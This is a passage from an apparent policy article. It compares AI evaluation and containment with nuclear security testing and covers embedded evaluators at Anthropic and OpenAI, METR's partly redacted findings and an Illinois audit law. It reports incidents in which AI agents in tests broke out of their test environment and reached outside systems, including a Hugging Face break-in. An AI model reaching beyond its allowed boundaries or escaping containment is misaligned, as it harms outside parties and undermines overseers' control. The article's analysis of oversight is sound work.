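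The number of cases is in dispute. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general alleges the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

In force-on-force terms, exercise control failed. Mock attackers at a nuclear plant still have only blanks if every other precaution fails. The AI agents had working tools, and their developers relied on the test environment's boundary to keep them away from everyone else. GAO's dirty-bomb tests are a better precedent because they stayed safe even when the sellers were fooled.

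Good containment matters more when a test is repeated. Developers can run an AI test thousands of times, which would solve the problem in nuclear security testing of drawing conclusions from two exercises. But if each run has a one in 1,000 chance of reaching an outside system, the chance that at least one of 1,000 runs will do so is 63 percent.

The incidents did lead to some correction. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. The companies made that decision themselves, whereas the NRC can order an owner to fix a fault.

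### Who chooses the evaluators?

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Both companies also signed a White House accord in which, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), developers pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

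Anthropic acted first. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have offices, company hardware and access to internal systems, though not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity group, needs approval to publish.

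OpenAI named four evaluators in November, and critics said the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) also includes OpenAI's reply that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that OpenAI had not met the pledge. He quotes a condition that bears directly on independence, under which Apollo Research may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, although Apollo may say when OpenAI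 has declined.

Nuclear security had a similar conflict of interest when Wackenhut supplied the mock attackers for plants that it guarded. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Accenture. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR takes no payment, but AI companies give it free use of their models, and it depends on them for access. Reuters reports that experts are concerned about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers.

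That dependence has not stopped METR from publishing criticism. After reviewing internal data for about 11 weeks, under an earlier agreement separate from the September pledge, it concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much development had sped up. But readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

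The NRC also keeps its most sensitive results secret, but it is a public agency and sees them in full. When a company redacts METR's evidence, a regulator may not see the redacted material. METR's right to announce that something is missing is a useful substitute for a regulator's access.

### The Illinois audit law

An Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* contrasts this with the laws in California and New York, which only require developers to describe how they use outside evaluators. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement, but that it was dropped in later negotiations.

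Its rules on auditors' financial ties are stricter than those of the voluntary schemes. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the signing, explains that an auditor may have no financial interest in the developer apart from its fee, and that the fee may not depend on the result. Under these rules, an evaluator in Accenture's position would probably have to give up its other business with the developer.

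The audit is much narrower than a mock attack. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the audit covers compliance with the law and the developer's internal controls, and NYU Stern points out that it holds companies to their own standards. A developer that plans only for a weak attacker could therefore pass by following its plan. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), developers must keep the unredacted audit reports, but no state body has an explicit right to see them.

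| | NRC exercise in 2025 | METR at Anthropic | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the testers | NRC inspectors lead, but the industry manages the attackers | Anthropic | The developer |
| What they examine | Whether guards defeat a mock attack | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Compliance and internal controls |
| Who can see the full results | The NRC | METR and Anthropic | The auditor and the developer |

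None of the AI arrangements gives an outsider the NRC's power to require repairs after a failed test. A RAND study of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors listed enforcement as one of four elements critical to compliance, along with capable institutions, clear requirements and verification. Amodei's proposal would add enforcement through a government agency that could block or withdraw a dangerous model, as aviation regulators can with aircraft. The agency would first have to decide which attackers a model must withstand, and that choice was contentious even for reactors.
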